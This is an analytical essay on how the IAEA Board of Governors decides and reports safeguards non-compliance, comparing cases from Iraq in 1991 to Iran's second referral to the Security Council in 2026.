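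The inspectors also lost evidence because of the delay. Iran demolished Lavisan, a site where they suspected weapons-related work, before they could determine what had happened there. At Parchin, a military base, Iran allowed them one highly restricted visit in early 2005, refused a follow-up, and let them back in only that November. But from late 2003 Iran acted as though its Additional Protocol were in force, and many of the inspectors' discoveries came from the access this gave them. Iran ended that arrangement as soon as the board voted to report it in February 2006. The loss of two years of those inspections therefore counts against an earlier report.

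Those who favoured waiting also had to consider how the Security Council would have responded in 2003. It was divided over Iraq, and many governments suspected that Washington wanted a report as a step towards another war. Bolton's memoirs are consistent with that suspicion. He wrote that he wasn't confident about the Council, but that "at least we could check the IAEA/UN box" before doing whatever else might prove necessary. The precedent of North Korea was also discouraging. The board reported it quickly in 1993, but the Council took more than a month to pass a resolution that, because of Chinese opposition, merely called on North Korea to comply. By 2006, patience with Iran had at least persuaded Russia and China to vote for reporting it.

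These are good arguments for delaying the report, but weaker ones for delaying the determination. In September 2005 the board declared Iran in non-compliance and held back the report. It could have done the same in November 2003 without breaking the EU3's later promise to Iran, which concerned only referral. The likely objection is that the United States would have used a determination to demand the report that the Statute requires, and that the pressure would have wrecked the talks. ElBaradei believed that referral was certain once the board had used the word "non-compliance", and the report did follow a little over four months after the 2005 determination.

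## Did the IAEA treat similar breaches alike?

In February 2004 ElBaradei told the board that Libya had been "in breach of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement, nearly the same words he had used about Iran three months earlier. The board found Libya in non-compliance within three weeks, but took 22 months to make the same finding about Iran. It never found South Korea or Egypt in non-compliance, although both had also failed to declare nuclear work.

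The cases differed in ways that might justify different treatment, but the board had no agreed definition of non-compliance against which to show that the differences justified it. As of 2015, the board had not tried to write a definition.

### What the staff count as a problem

The secretariat does have working terms for smaller irregularities, which Findlay takes from its 2001 glossary. A *discrepancy* is an inconsistency in the records, such as one between the uranium a plant has logged and the uranium its government has reported. An *anomaly* is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or that prevents the agency from ruling diversion out. Examples include a broken IAEA seal and a refused inspection. A discrepancy also counts as an anomaly if it involves a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of nuclear material needed for one bomb. The agency set these amounts in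 the late 1970s, and some critics consider them too high.

Romania's 100 milligrams of plutonium was far below a significant quantity. Blix told the board in 1992 that the safeguards system was not designed to detect so little, but that states still had to observe their agreements scrupulously. One anomaly was Syria's refusal of an inspection at a small research reactor in Damascus. At a briefing for governors in February 2010, the agency's legal adviser said that a flat refusal would "not be consistent with safeguards obligations". According to a leaked US cable, he had audibly begun to say "violation" and stopped himself. Heinonen said privately that he would have called it non-compliance.

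None of these terms has legal status. Findlay infers that staff do not regard a discrepancy or an anomaly as non-compliance that they must report, although many would qualify if the rules were read literally. But the agency's lawyers require staff to prove relatively little. Safeguards under the model agreement are meant to detect the diversion of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors need to show only that material is missing, not that it went into a bomb.

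Two paragraphs of the model agreement also let the board act without deciding whether a state has broken the rules. Under paragraph 18, it can call on a state to take any step that is "essential and urgent" for verification, even during arbitration with that state. The board used that phrase in February 1993 when it told North Korea to let inspectors into two sites. Under paragraph 19, the board may report a state to the Security Council when the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. When North Korea kept the sites closed, the board reported it to the Council, citing both paragraph 19 and Article XII.C of the Statute.

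Lawyers disagree about how this optional wording fits with the Statute's mandatory wording. The IAEA's legal office concluded in November 2003 that the board could choose whether to report, but did not share this opinion with the board. Rockwood, a specialist in the agency's law, argues that the Statute applies to a state only through its safeguards agreement. Some states with such agreements are not members of the IAEA, so in her view the duty to report them can't come from the Statute. The opposing argument is that the Statute binds the agency itself, whatever a state has signed, and that paragraph 19 refers back to Article XII.C.

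Ford (2009), a former US official, takes the strictest view in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*. He holds that non-compliance is a factual question for inspectors and that the board must pass on their report. This goes too far, because Article XII.C leaves the finding to the board. Ford is more persuasive when he argues that an agency loses authority if it demands exact observance from Iran but treats its own Statute as optional.

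### Eight cases compared

Between 1991 and 2015 the secretariat brought eight states to the board's attention over breaches of their safeguards agreements. The table follows Findlay's comparison except on Iraq. He marks the last column "not applicable" for Iraq because the Security Council had opened the case itself, but he also writes that the board reported Iraq anyway. The row for Iran leaves out the board's decisions of 2025 and 2026.

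| State and year of the board's decision | Director General's term | Board's term | Did the board tell the Security Council? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Non-compliance | Non-compliance | Yes |
| Romania, 1992 | Non-compliance (oral report) | Non-compliance | Yes, for information |
| North Korea, 1993 | Non-compliance | Non-compliance | Yes |
| Iran, 2005 | Breach | Non-compliance | Yes, in 2006 |
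| Libya, 2004 | Breach | Non-compliance | Yes, for information |
| South Korea, 2004 | Failures to report; "serious concern" | Same as the Director General's | No |
| Egypt, 2005 | Repeated failures; "matter of concern" | Same as the Director General's | No |
| Syria, 2011 | None of these | Non-compliance | Yes |

Until 1993 the Director General and the board used the same word. From 2003 the Director General's wording did not reliably predict what the board would do. The board found Syria in non-compliance, for example, after a report that did not mention a breach. As the last column shows, all six states that the board found in non-compliance eventually reached the Security Council, and the other two did not. The board therefore exercised its discretion mainly in deciding whether to make a finding.

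#### Libya: a weapons programme, reported "for information"

Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that Libya would give up its weapons of mass destruction. His officials told ElBaradei they had been working on uranium enrichment for more than a decade and had obtained documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Of the four states ElBaradei reported to the board between 2003 and 2005, only Libya admitted to a weapons programme.

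In March 2004 the board found Libya in non-compliance, praised it for correcting the problem, and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Statute has no such category of report. The board had improvised it for Romania, and it suited Libya, which wanted assurance that nobody on the Council would use the report to justify an attack. The board could not limit what the Council did with the information, but the Council's five permanent members also sat on the board, and presumably they had agreed that the Council would not act on the report.

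The Council's president welcomed Libya's decision. According to Goldschmidt's *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), the United States then stopped applying a sanctions law to Libya and later removed it from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, France discussed nuclear cooperation with it, and Libya took a seat on the Security Council in 2008. Goldschmidt concludes that a report to the Council need not lead to punishment. Libya had admitted to more than Iran and fared much better, which makes sense if the purpose of safeguards is to bring states back into compliance. Several governments also hoped that Libya's example would encourage Iran to cooperate.

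#### South Korea and Egypt: no finding

In August 2004 South Korea told the agency that scientists at a state research institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers four years earlier. Inspectors then learned of further undeclared work, including an experiment in separating plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said it had not known of these experiments or authorised them. ElBaradei called the failure to report them "a matter of serious concern". The board's chair repeated the phrase in a summary of the discussion but added that the quantities were not significant, and the board took no further action.

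Romania is the closest comparison to South Korea. Its government had also voluntarily reported a tiny amount of sensitive material and corrected the breach, yet the board used the word "non-compliance" and informed the Security Council. The breaches do not explain why the board treated South Korea more leniently, since South Korea's were, if anything, worse. Goldschmidt notes that South Korea had refused inspectors' requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003 and had not admitted to the plutonium work when the subject came up in 1999.

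Politics explains the difference in treatment better. Romania's new rulers were happy to discredit the communist government they had replaced, and ElBaradei thought this was why they had asked for an inspection. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington against being treated like North Korea and Iran. John Bolton suggested reporting South Korea to the Security Council, which some observers saw as preparation for reporting Iran, but the US ambassador told the board that the violation was not worth reporting. Goldschmidt adds that a report would have been embarrassing because South Korea was taking part in the six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. He also notes that the board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were far more serious. This delay made it awkward for the board to be strict with other countries.

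Egypt's case came before the board three months later, and Goldschmidt thinks the governors probably had the South Korean precedent in mind. IAEA staff had noticed scientific publications describing work Egypt had never declared. The undeclared material included 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal and some fuel rods enriched to 10%. Between 1990 and 2003, Egyptian scientists had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. Egypt said it had been unclear about its obligations. ElBaradei called the repeated failures "a matter of concern", omitting the word "serious", which he had used for South Korea. The board again responded only with a summary by its chair.

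Goldschmidt rejects the excuses offered for Egypt. If publication made up for a failure to declare, he argues, any state could protect a secret programme by printing something about it somewhere. He also points out that the board had not dismissed Iran's undeclared experiments as trivial, although their quantities could be called small too. Iran had tested centrifuges with less than 2 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, and its other experiments had used about 400 kilograms each of uranium tetrafluoride and uranium dioxide and 30 kilograms of uranium metal. But he accepts that Egypt and South Korea differed importantly from Iran, because inspectors found no military involvement or systematic policy of concealment in either country. That is a good reason for a milder consequence but a weaker one for making no finding, because the board had already found Romania and Libya in non-compliance and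 asked for nothing more.

#### Syria: a finding without proof

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. US officials later told the IAEA that it had been an unfinished nuclear reactor. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors' samples contained particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli bombs and the site had been a missile facility, and it refused to let the inspectors return.

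After three years of this, Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, reported that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" and that Syria should have declared it. He did not use the words "non-compliance", "breach" or "violation". In June 2011 the board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and one governor absent. Russia, which voted against, argued that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Council had taken no action on the report by 2015.

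Because Syria was keeping inspectors out, the governors could have taken the easier option of relying on paragraph 19 and saying only that the agency was unable to verify. John Carlson, an Australian safeguards expert, had proposed using paragraph 19 for inconclusive investigations and Article XII.C for clear breaches. The board instead made a full finding of non-compliance based on a probability. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the safeguards department, called this "a new tool for the IAEA" but a weaker one than a clear determination. He would first have demanded a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine ones, because a Syrian refusal would have given the board's report more substance.

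The vote was also the most divided on a finding of non-compliance. Support had fallen from 31 votes against Iraq to 28 against North Korea, 22 against Iran and 17 against Syria. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, explains the decline first by growing politicisation of the board, then adds that the evidence had become more technical and ambiguous and that accused states had begun to support one another. Four votes, each on different facts, are too few to separate the effects of these causes.

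### Would fixed criteria have helped?

Goldschmidt wants the board to treat any special report on a single state as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General explicitly says otherwise. He also wanted the board to retroactively declare South Korea and Egypt non-compliant and report both to the Security Council for information. His main reason is that inconsistency gives violators an argument. Iran claimed that its referral was illegal because inspectors had never concluded that there was "non-compliance". Goldschmidt answers that ElBaradei had not used the word about Libya either, yet the board still reported Libya. But he thinks the lenient treatment of South Korea and Egypt complicated what should have been a simple point.

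Findlay objects that this would make the process automatic when it has benefited from flexibility. The proposal is less rigid than that, because Goldschmidt would still let the board decide that the circumstances did not warrant a formal finding. But the board would have to explain why a reported state was *not* in non-compliance, a question it could avoid in the South Korean and Egyptian cases.

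Findlay argues more broadly that no definition of non-compliance will settle the cases that matter most. Flagrant violations and clerical errors are easy to classify, but most real cases start with ambiguous signals and no proof. In 2004 Australia proposed that only breaches with possible implications for international peace and security should count as non-compliance. Findlay replies that the Security Council should judge those implications, and that the size of a breach is a poor guide to them. North Korea's undeclared material was also small at first, but turned out to be a sign of a weapons programme. Carlson listed questions for the board, such as whether the quantities were "significant" and whether the state had "obstructed" inspectors, but Findlay expects any accused government to contest each of those words.

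In September 2010 Peter Jenkins, the former British governor on the IAEA board, listed five features shared by the cases reported to the Security Council. One was evidence that the state had kept nuclear material out of safeguards or diverted it. Nine months later the board found Syria in non-compliance over an undeclared building, without relying on undeclared material. If the governors had made his list a binding test, it would not have covered the next case. Jenkins had warned against a precise definition for this reason, and preferred to let precedents accumulate as they do in case law.

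Goldschmidt's own list of clear violations fits the Syrian case better, because it includes starting to build a nuclear facility without telling the agency, if the state has agreed to give such notice. It also includes the kind of undeclared material found in South Korea and Egypt. The list covers all these cases because it leaves out seriousness almost entirely, so the board would still have to decide how much each violation mattered.

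Findlay justifies the board's discretion by pointing to ambiguous cases, but the facts about South Korea and Egypt were fairly clear by the time the board discussed them, since both governments had admitted to much of the work. The board made no finding of non-compliance against either, yet it made one against Syria, where the evidence was much less certain. In practice, the governors used their discretion more to spare states that cooperated or had influential allies than to deal with doubtful evidence.

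The two men agree more on outcomes than on principle. Findlay recommends that the board report even minor or corrected non-compliance to the Security Council, at least for information. Had the board followed that advice, it would have treated South Korea and Egypt much like Romania. It would only have had to be willing to use the word "non-compliance" about a friendly state, without defining seriousness. The objection is that the word became an accusation after 2003, which it had hardly been in 1992, and governments might resist it even if the consequences were mild.

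### What reaches the board, and in whose words

These comparisons cover only cases that the secretariat chose to bring to the board. In 1985, the safeguards historians David Fischer and Paul Szasz described an informal understanding that staff would settle trivial deviations among themselves. Each month the head of the safeguards department gives the Director General a list of discrepancies and anomalies, most of which have ordinary causes such as broken equipment. The board could not consider every item, but it has little chance of noticing if staff are more patient with some countries than with others.

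Heinonen says the IAEA had suspicions about South Korea for up to a decade before 2004, though other former safeguards staff dispute this. Carlson recalls that South Korean officials once turned inspectors away from a laboratory because the country had not yet ratified its Additional Protocol, and told them to come back in a year. The officials may have been within their rights, but a year's delay would have given them time to clean the laboratory.

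A second Egyptian case shows how useful this control over what reaches the board can be. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at an Egyptian research centre. When an IAEA official mentioned the finding at a conference, Egypt's ambassador sent ElBaradei a letter accusing the agency of incompetence or ill will. ElBaradei, also an Egyptian, told him to withdraw it or the board would receive a detailed account of Egypt's own failings. Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days. Although the staff had still not identified the source of the particles, the board never received a special report on them. The agency described the finding in a one-page section of its annual safeguards report for 2008, which it distributes only to member states.

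The episode also weakens one of Goldschmidt's arguments. If every special report implied non-compliance, the staff might write fewer of them and put awkward findings in the annual report instead. He thinks this risk is very low because a cover-up would ruin the agency's credibility if discovered. Yet he complains in the same article that Egypt disappeared from the annual reports after 2004 while questions about it remained open.

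Once the staff decide to report a case, the safeguards department writes a draft and the Director General's office revises it. Blix, who had about five advisers, reportedly left the drafts largely alone because he had consulted everyone beforehand. ElBaradei doubled the number of advisers and had early drafts sent to his office, where the advisers adjusted the language. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, says that ElBaradei never altered a report substantially, but asked the department to justify its recommendations and sometimes suggested waiting until a case was clearer. Heinonen complains that waiting gave guilty states time to fix the problem. Amano enlarged the office again. Secretariat officials say he left the technical details alone and concentrated on the conclusions, which he had to defend before the board.

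Some revision is reasonable, since the Director General answers for the report and few governors can follow raw technical findings. But governments know where the drafts are and try to influence them. In 1997, while preparing a long report on Iraq's dismantled nuclear programme, Blix struck out several open questions that he considered "very petty". The United States wanted more questions kept open, and one of its officials, Robert Einhorn, travelled to Vienna several times to dispute those the inspectors were ready to close. France, Russia and China asked the agency to stop investigating the past and only monitor. The secretariat refused both demands, and Findlay thinks it could do so because the governments disagreed with each other.

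## What followed when Iran was reported, in 2006 and in 2026?

Iran responded to the board's February 2006 vote by immediately ending the wider inspections it had allowed since late 2003. In July 2006 the Security Council adopted resolution 1696, which ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. Iran refused, and in December the Council imposed its first sanctions in resolution 1737, restricting sensitive nuclear trade and freezing assets. Further resolutions in 2007, 2008 and 2010 covered arms transfers, finance and more named organisations, according to the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), a Washington advocacy group that favours diplomacy.

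When the board reported Iran to the Security Council a second time, in September 2026, Russia and China voted against the report, and by late November the Council had adopted no measure in response. By then, Israel and the United States had bombed the sites inspectors most wanted to see.

### What the first referral caused

The loss of access is the easiest consequence to trace to the 2006 referral. Once Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, inspectors could still visit declared nuclear sites but had much less information for finding undeclared ones. Iran was then secretly working on an enrichment plant at Fordow. Western intelligence services discovered it, and its exposure in 2009 forced Iran to place it under safeguards, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025). The inspectors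 might have missed Fordow even with the protocol in force, but losing the protocol reduced their chances of finding it.

Iran had announced the restart of its centrifuge work a month before the vote, so the referral did not cause the restart. The work continued after the referral.

The referral contributed to the UN sanctions but did not make them inevitable. The Council first issued an order and imposed sanctions only after Iran disobeyed it. Russia and China could have vetoed each resolution, and in January 2006 they had agreed to the report to the Council but not to sanctions. The Council could also have taken up the case without the board, as it had with Iraq.

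Much of Iran's economic isolation came from measures that did not depend on the IAEA. The United States added sanctions under its own laws, and these damaged Iran's trade with many other countries. NIAC cites a World Bank finding that Iran's non-oil economy hardly grew on average between 2012 and 2015. But that period began almost six years after the referral, and NIAC accepts that sanctions were not the only cause of the weak growth.

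In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 and suspended its earlier resolutions. The referral helped bring about the sanctions, which probably helped bring Iran to the agreement, but so much else happened between 2006 and 2015 that the referral deserves only a small share of the credit.

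The United States left the deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still verifying that Iran was carrying it out. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had resumed under the deal.

### The second determination

From 2019 inspectors investigated four places where Iran had declared no nuclear work: Lavisan-Shian, Marivan, Varamin and Turquzabad. Iran had demolished the Lavisan-Shian site during the first investigation. In November 2024 the board asked Rafael Grossi, the Director General since 2019, for a comprehensive report, and he delivered the 22-page report on 31 May 2025.

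Grossi's staff concluded that the first three places had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s. They also concluded that Iran had kept leftover nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, before moving it to an unknown location. They could not account for some of the uranium that Iran had used in undeclared uranium metal experiments between 1995 and 2000. They classed the questions about Lavisan-Shian and Marivan as "no longer outstanding", but explained that this did not mean "resolved".

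On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting, DW reported. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The text of the resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), combines all three of the legal routes to the Security Council:

1. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance.
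2. Under Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, it found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons.
3. Under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, it found that Grossi's inability to confirm that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions within the Security Council's competence.

The governors then put off the report, as they had in September 2005, saying in almost the same words that the board would "address the timing and content" of it later. They also expressed support for the talks then under way between the United States and Iran.

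The non-compliance finding concerned Iran's failure to explain old, undeclared work. The more urgent worry in 2025 was its growing stock of declared uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, roughly 90%. The board noted Grossi's "serious concern" about this stock in the preamble but did not include the stock in the finding.

Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined. The attacks lasted until 24 June, and the IAEA stopped its inspections because of them, according to its later report to the board (IAEA, 2025).

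### Fifteen months from determination to referral

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants and left inspectors unable to count the uranium. The IAEA estimated that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. In September 2026 it still could not determine how much had survived, although it believed more than 200 kilograms remained at one site.

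Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. On 9 September 2025 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed with the IAEA on an arrangement to restart it, but the return of UN sanctions superseded it within three weeks. The EU3 had brought the sanctions back through a procedure in the 2015 deal known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Iran's supporters therefore could not block the sanctions with a veto. They needed nine votes to keep them lifted, and any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could have vetoed their resolution.

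On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted failed in the Security Council by 4 votes to 9, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. A week later the Council rejected a six-month extension by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *10006th Meeting (PM)*. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran said it would suspend the new arrangement with the IAEA.

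The EU3 had based their request on Iran's breaches of the 2015 deal, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. They did not need the board's determination, which the board had not yet reported to the Council. But Britain later justified the snapback by citing more than 60 IAEA reports on Iran's nuclear escalation. The most serious UN measure of the second round thus relied on the inspectors' technical findings but bypassed the procedure in Article XII.C.

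In a resolution on 20 November 2025, the IAEA board asked Grossi to resume reporting on the restored Council resolutions and to send those reports to the Council as well. The board also called on Iran to provide precise information on its nuclear material. Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran then formally cancelled the September arrangement.

A second, longer war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026. By the summer the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" at all of Iran's declared facilities. This is the unbroken record that inspectors build from visits, seals and cameras. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, told the Security Council in July that the gap extended to centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that the agency did not think it could restore the lost knowledge. In the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*,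 a transcript of that meeting, DiCarlo also describes a memorandum that the United States and Iran signed on 17 June. They agreed to dilute the enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, but the fighting soon resumed.

The board made its second determination of non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the date Murphy (2026) gives in a Reuters story, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Davenport and Rostampour (2026), writing in Arms Control Today, date it to June 2026 and explain it by Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites. But the board "finds" Iran in non-compliance in the June 2025 resolution. In the resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), it only "recalls" that finding and regrets that Iran has not corrected the problem "over the past 12 months". The 2026 resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10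 abstentions.

The date matters for judging Iran's defence because the board made its finding before the first bomb fell. The board therefore cannot have based the finding on Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed buildings, a complaint it added a year later.

The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 in resolution GOV/2026/61. The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3 (Russia, China and Niger), with 8 abstentions and one member not voting. The governors asked Grossi to send the Council and the General Assembly the new resolution, those of June 2025 and June 2026, and his latest report, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Such a resolution needs only a simple majority of those voting. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) states that it needs two thirds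 of the 35 members, but under that rule the referral would have failed by one vote.

The four sponsors, the United States and the EU3, presented the vote as a formality. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they argued that the resolution served "one narrow purpose", which was to carry out the board's duty to report under the Statute. They listed the meetings at which the board had put this off: June, September and November 2025, then March and June 2026. They added that reporting was no more optional than safeguards were. Yet they had helped to delay the report for almost fifteen months, more than three times as long as in the first round.

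### Iran's objections and the replies

Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, argued that Iran had never been in non-compliance, because the supposed violations resulted from the attacks. His argument fails against the June 2025 determination, which concerned conduct between 2019 and the attacks. It is stronger against the June 2026 resolution, in which the governors faulted Iran for withholding access to bombed sites but did not mention who had bombed them.

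Baghaei also asked why Western governments needed another referral if, as they claimed, the old Council resolutions were already back in force. Another referral gave them little practical benefit, because the Council was already receiving Grossi's reports. The sponsors could justify it only by citing the Statute and their hope that a Council debate would show collective resolve.

#### Intelligence from hostile states

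Iran complains that the IAEA relies on material from hostile intelligence services, and the agency does receive such material. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive on Iran's past nuclear weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran, and the Institute for Science and International Security writes that the IAEA now holds all of it. The institute also says member states gave the agency more "actionable information" in the years after the first referral. It dates that referral to September 2005, though the board had only made its non-compliance determination by then.

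The IAEA could hardly do without such help, because its inspectors mostly see what a government declares, and a government with a secret site will not declare it. Outsiders exposed both Natanz and Fordow. But a government hostile to the accused state has a motive to forge documents, and it can also mislead with genuine ones by handing over only those that damage that state.

The best protection is for inspectors to treat a tip as a reason to look and then gather their own evidence. They did this in the case behind the 2025 determination. The board relied on uranium particles found at several undeclared places and on Iran's failure to give a "technically credible" explanation for them. The particles remain evidence even if the archive is in doubt. Iran's objection has more force against the conclusion that several sites belonged to one "structured programme", because particles alone cannot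 show how a programme was organised. The staff presumably needed documents or other information for that.

The institute, which wanted a referral in 2025, criticised the staff for using too little of the archive. They had left out most of the roughly fifteen other major sites it describes and had not named the weapons programme, the Amad Plan. The institute considers this a failure to give a full assessment, but the omissions also suggest that the staff did not simply adopt the account Israel supplied.

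#### Inspection under attack

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible" and that wartime conditions prevented Iran from preparing information about them. Fighting was in fact under way that week. US forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

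The sponsors accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but cited the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason currently kept inspectors out and that inspections could resume at short notice. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the sponsors also said that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances". According to FDD, the IAEA has rejected Iran's arguments as legally invalid.

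Two details weaken Najafi's claim. Iran had not told the agency the exact location of its fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it could have done without sending anyone into the ruins. On 24 September, President Masoud Pezeshkian also said Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. If an agreement would make inspections possible, the obstacle is at least partly a political choice.

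However, Iran has a security reason for not declaring where its remaining uranium is, which the sponsors did not address. An accurate declaration would help anyone planning to bomb the uranium, and President Trump had said the United States might strike again. NIAC argues that renewed inspections need practical arrangements for damaged sites and the risk of further attacks, but it does not accept that risk as grounds for suspending verification indefinitely. In September 2026, Iran asked the IAEA's General Conference to consider a ban on attacking safeguarded facilities. States have less reason to open their sites to inspectors if doing so does not protect those sites.

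### Did the 2025 determination give cover for the strikes?

Israel attacked the day after the board's vote, and Tehran accused the agency of paving the way for the war, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *IAEA passes resolution demanding nuclear access from Iran; Tehran rejects*. The accusation could mean that the vote caused the attack, determined its timing, or helped the attackers justify it, and the evidence is different for each.

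Little evidence suggests that the vote caused the attack. Governments were already preparing for a conflict. On 11 June, the day before the vote, Iran threatened to hit US bases in the region if fighting broke out, SpaceWar reported. An air campaign against several nuclear sites also takes much longer than a day to plan. When the second war began in February 2026, the board had made no finding against Iran since the vote eight months earlier.

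The claim about timing is more plausible. A government that had already decided to attack would have had good reason to wait one more day for an international body to condemn its target. In *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, Sanaa Alvira, a former fellow in the IAEA's safeguards department, mentions reports that Israel timed its strikes to the resolution and used it as a justification for war. But Alvira does not describe the evidence behind those reports, and the dates alone cannot show whether the timing was planned.

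The third version, that the finding made the strikes easier to justify, is the most persuasive. A finding of non-compliance doesn't require proof of a weapons programme, but Alvira warns that people could mistake it for such proof. The United States also made it harder to dismiss the charge that the finding was cover for the strikes. It co-sponsored the resolution. Its envoy told the board that week that Washington was "negotiating in good faith", with another round of talks due on the Sunday, but the United States was bombing Iran within days.

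The resolution does not support using force. The governors endorsed diplomacy and held back from even reporting Iran to the Security Council, the only body that could have authorised an attack. Their finding concerned undeclared work at old sites, whereas the heaviest damage was to enrichment plants that Iran had declared and inspectors had been visiting. Anyone who cited the finding as a reason to bomb those plants went beyond what the board had decided.

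The board still had good reason to make the finding. Australia's mission in Vienna argued before the vote that failing to act after such "prolonged, serious non-compliance" would undermine the board's role in the whole safeguards system. If the governors had put off an accurate finding because someone might misuse it, any state could have delayed their work by threatening war. But they knew that war was possible, and they could have stated in the resolution that non-compliance was not proof of a weapons programme. That would probably not have stopped Israel, but it would have made the finding harder to misuse.

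### Two different Security Councils

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Determination | 24 September 2005: 22 for, 1 against, 12 abstaining | 12 June 2025: 19 for, 3 against, 11 abstaining |
| Referral | 4 February 2006: 27 for, 3 against, 5 abstaining | 9 September 2026: 23 for, 3 against, 8 abstaining |
| Russia and China | Abstained on the determination, voted for the referral | Voted against both |
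| Security Council afterwards | Binding demand within six months, sanctions within eleven | Debates, and a veto of the sanctions panel |

In each round, support on the IAEA Board grew by a similar amount between the two votes. But in the first round the new supporters included Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, after the bargain of January 2006 won them over. In the second round the EU3 and the United States waited even longer but did not win over either country.

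The strikes cannot fully explain the change, because Russia and China had already voted against the determination the day before the first strike. Their later arguments concern American conduct and whether the snapback was valid. On 1 October 2026, when the UN General Assembly debated the veto, China blamed the impasse on the US withdrawal from the 2015 deal, the US "maximum pressure" campaign, and two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

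Russia and China also maintain that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme ended with it. At a meeting in June 2026, according to the UN transcript, Russia added that the sanctions committee had ceased to exist in 2015 and that the Council had never decided to revive it. Britain and France reply that the snapback took effect three weeks before the resolution was due to expire, which kept it in force and brought the committee back. The snapback required no new Council decision, so the lack of one is a weak argument against it.

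In July 2026 Russia tried to stop the Security Council from discussing Iran at all. It lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the Council split the same way in September over a US draft to keep the panel of experts on the Iran sanctions going for another year. The veto did apply to this vote because it was on a matter of substance, so the votes against by Russia and China defeated the draft.

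That veto came about a week after the referral. The Council had met on Iran the day after the board's vote, and several members had called for the sanctions committee to resume its work in full. Russia's envoy, Vasily Nebenzya, replied that Moscow would not allow sanctions to return "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Western governments consider the sanctions to have been in force since September 2025, but after the veto they had to apply them without the UN experts meant to monitor compliance.

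On 27 October the Council took up the referral. Grossi urged Iran to give inspectors access "without any further delay" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Russia denied that the meeting was legal and China criticised US policy, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *China slams US policy on Iran*, 2026).

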